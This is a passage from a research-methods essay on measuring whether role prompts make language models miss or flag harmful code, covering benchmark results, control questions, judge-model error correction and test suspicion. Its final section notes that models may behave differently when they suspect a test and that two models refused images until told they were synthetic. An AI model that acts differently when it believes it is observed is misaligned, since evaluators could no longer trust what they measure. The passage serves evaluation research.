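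*Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) tested a stronger version of this idea. Each of the 820 prompts in one benchmark combined an ordinary programming task with an instruction to give a variable an offensive name. The table shows how often two models wrote correct code without the offensive word and also warned the user.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
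| Nothing | 2.2% | 17.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 6.6% | 17.9% |
| A short safety reminder | 22.6% | 40.0% |
| A required safety check and code review before coding | 64.0% | 88.7% |

General reasoning hardly helped, and the required check helped far more than the reminder. But the check also included an instruction to neutralise harmful content and a worked example of the same kind of renaming. Without the example, the figure for GPT-5.4-mini fell to 70.1%. Every prompt contained an offensive word, so the test couldn't measure whether the check also causes needless warnings.

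The purpose question should therefore be neutral, include no example and be asked about twins as well as harmful programs. It also needs a control question of similar length, such as "What data does this program take in, and what does it produce?" Otherwise any benefit might come simply from having to describe the program. The answer to the purpose question doesn't count as a mention, since the model was asked for it, so only what the model says and does afterwards counts.

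The question helps if d′ for the later concerns and actions is higher than after the control question and the twins still get working repairs. If flags on twins rise so much that d′ stays the same, the question has only made the model more cautious. Showing that it reverses an effect of the debugger role, rather than correcting a general lack of attention, also requires a larger benefit in that role than without one. This comparison has eight cells and, without pairing, needs about 840 programs per cell if the debugger flags 80% of harmful programs after the control question, the rate in the other three harmful cells is 90%, and the rate for twins is 20% throughout.

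If the question has little effect, having a second model check the report may still help. Shin gave another model reports that had all omitted the dangerous finding, along with the original description and an open request to look for omissions. The model found every omission in 24 scenarios and raised three false alerts in 24 scenarios without a second danger.

### Wording, judges and suspicion

Each role needs perhaps ten wordings, because the effect of a role can depend on how it is worded. When Shahriar and colleagues contrasted a prestigious author with an inexperienced one, Llama 3.3's hit rate differed by 17.6 points with one wording and 45.9 with the other. The wordings should be similar in length, spread evenly over the programs, and free of words such as "expert" or "senior". Half should give only the job title and half should add a checklist like those in Anthropic's sample prompts,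 because the checklist may direct the model's attention more than the title does.

There will be tens of thousands of replies, so another language model will have to score most of them. Kilov and colleagues compare this to students marking each other's homework, since the judge may lack the moral sensitivity it is supposed to measure. The problem is smaller here because the researchers already know which programs are harmful, and the judge only has to decide whether a reply expresses concern about somebody.

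Even so, a judge that reads some roles' replies less accurately can create an effect from nothing. Suppose that a model raises a concern about 90% of harmful programs both with and without the debugger role. The judge detects 95% of these concerns when there is no role but only 85% in the debugger's terser replies, and it wrongly sees a concern in 2% of the other replies. The measured rates are then 85.7% and 76.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such figures with the judge's error rates on a sample that people have also scored:

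true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of real concerns that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly passes over. With separate error rates for each role, the formula gives 90% both for the debugger and for the condition without a role. If the researchers apply the error rates from the condition without a role to the debugger, the debugger's figure falls to 80%, which creates a false version of the effect they are looking for. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which sharing error rates between two models reversed the apparent difference between them. Human raters should therefore score a sample of replies from every role. Young and Moody also recommend using judges from several companies and publishing in advance the criteria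 for choosing prompts.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Two OpenAI models refused to read Shin's medical images until a system message described the images as synthetic research material. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, telling models that someone was observing their reasoning raised their mentions of the hints by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. Whether a model thinks the material is real may therefore matter more than whether it thinks someone is watching.

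Each request should come in a new conversation, so that no model sees a program next to its twin, and the code should look like part of a real project. Researchers could ask afterwards whether the model suspected a test, but they shouldn't discard the replies where it did, because a role prompt may arouse suspicion and the remaining replies would then not be comparable across roles. It would be better to put the same programs in both realistic and obviously artificial projects. If the debugger role had a similar effect in both, suspicion would be an unlikely explanation for it.
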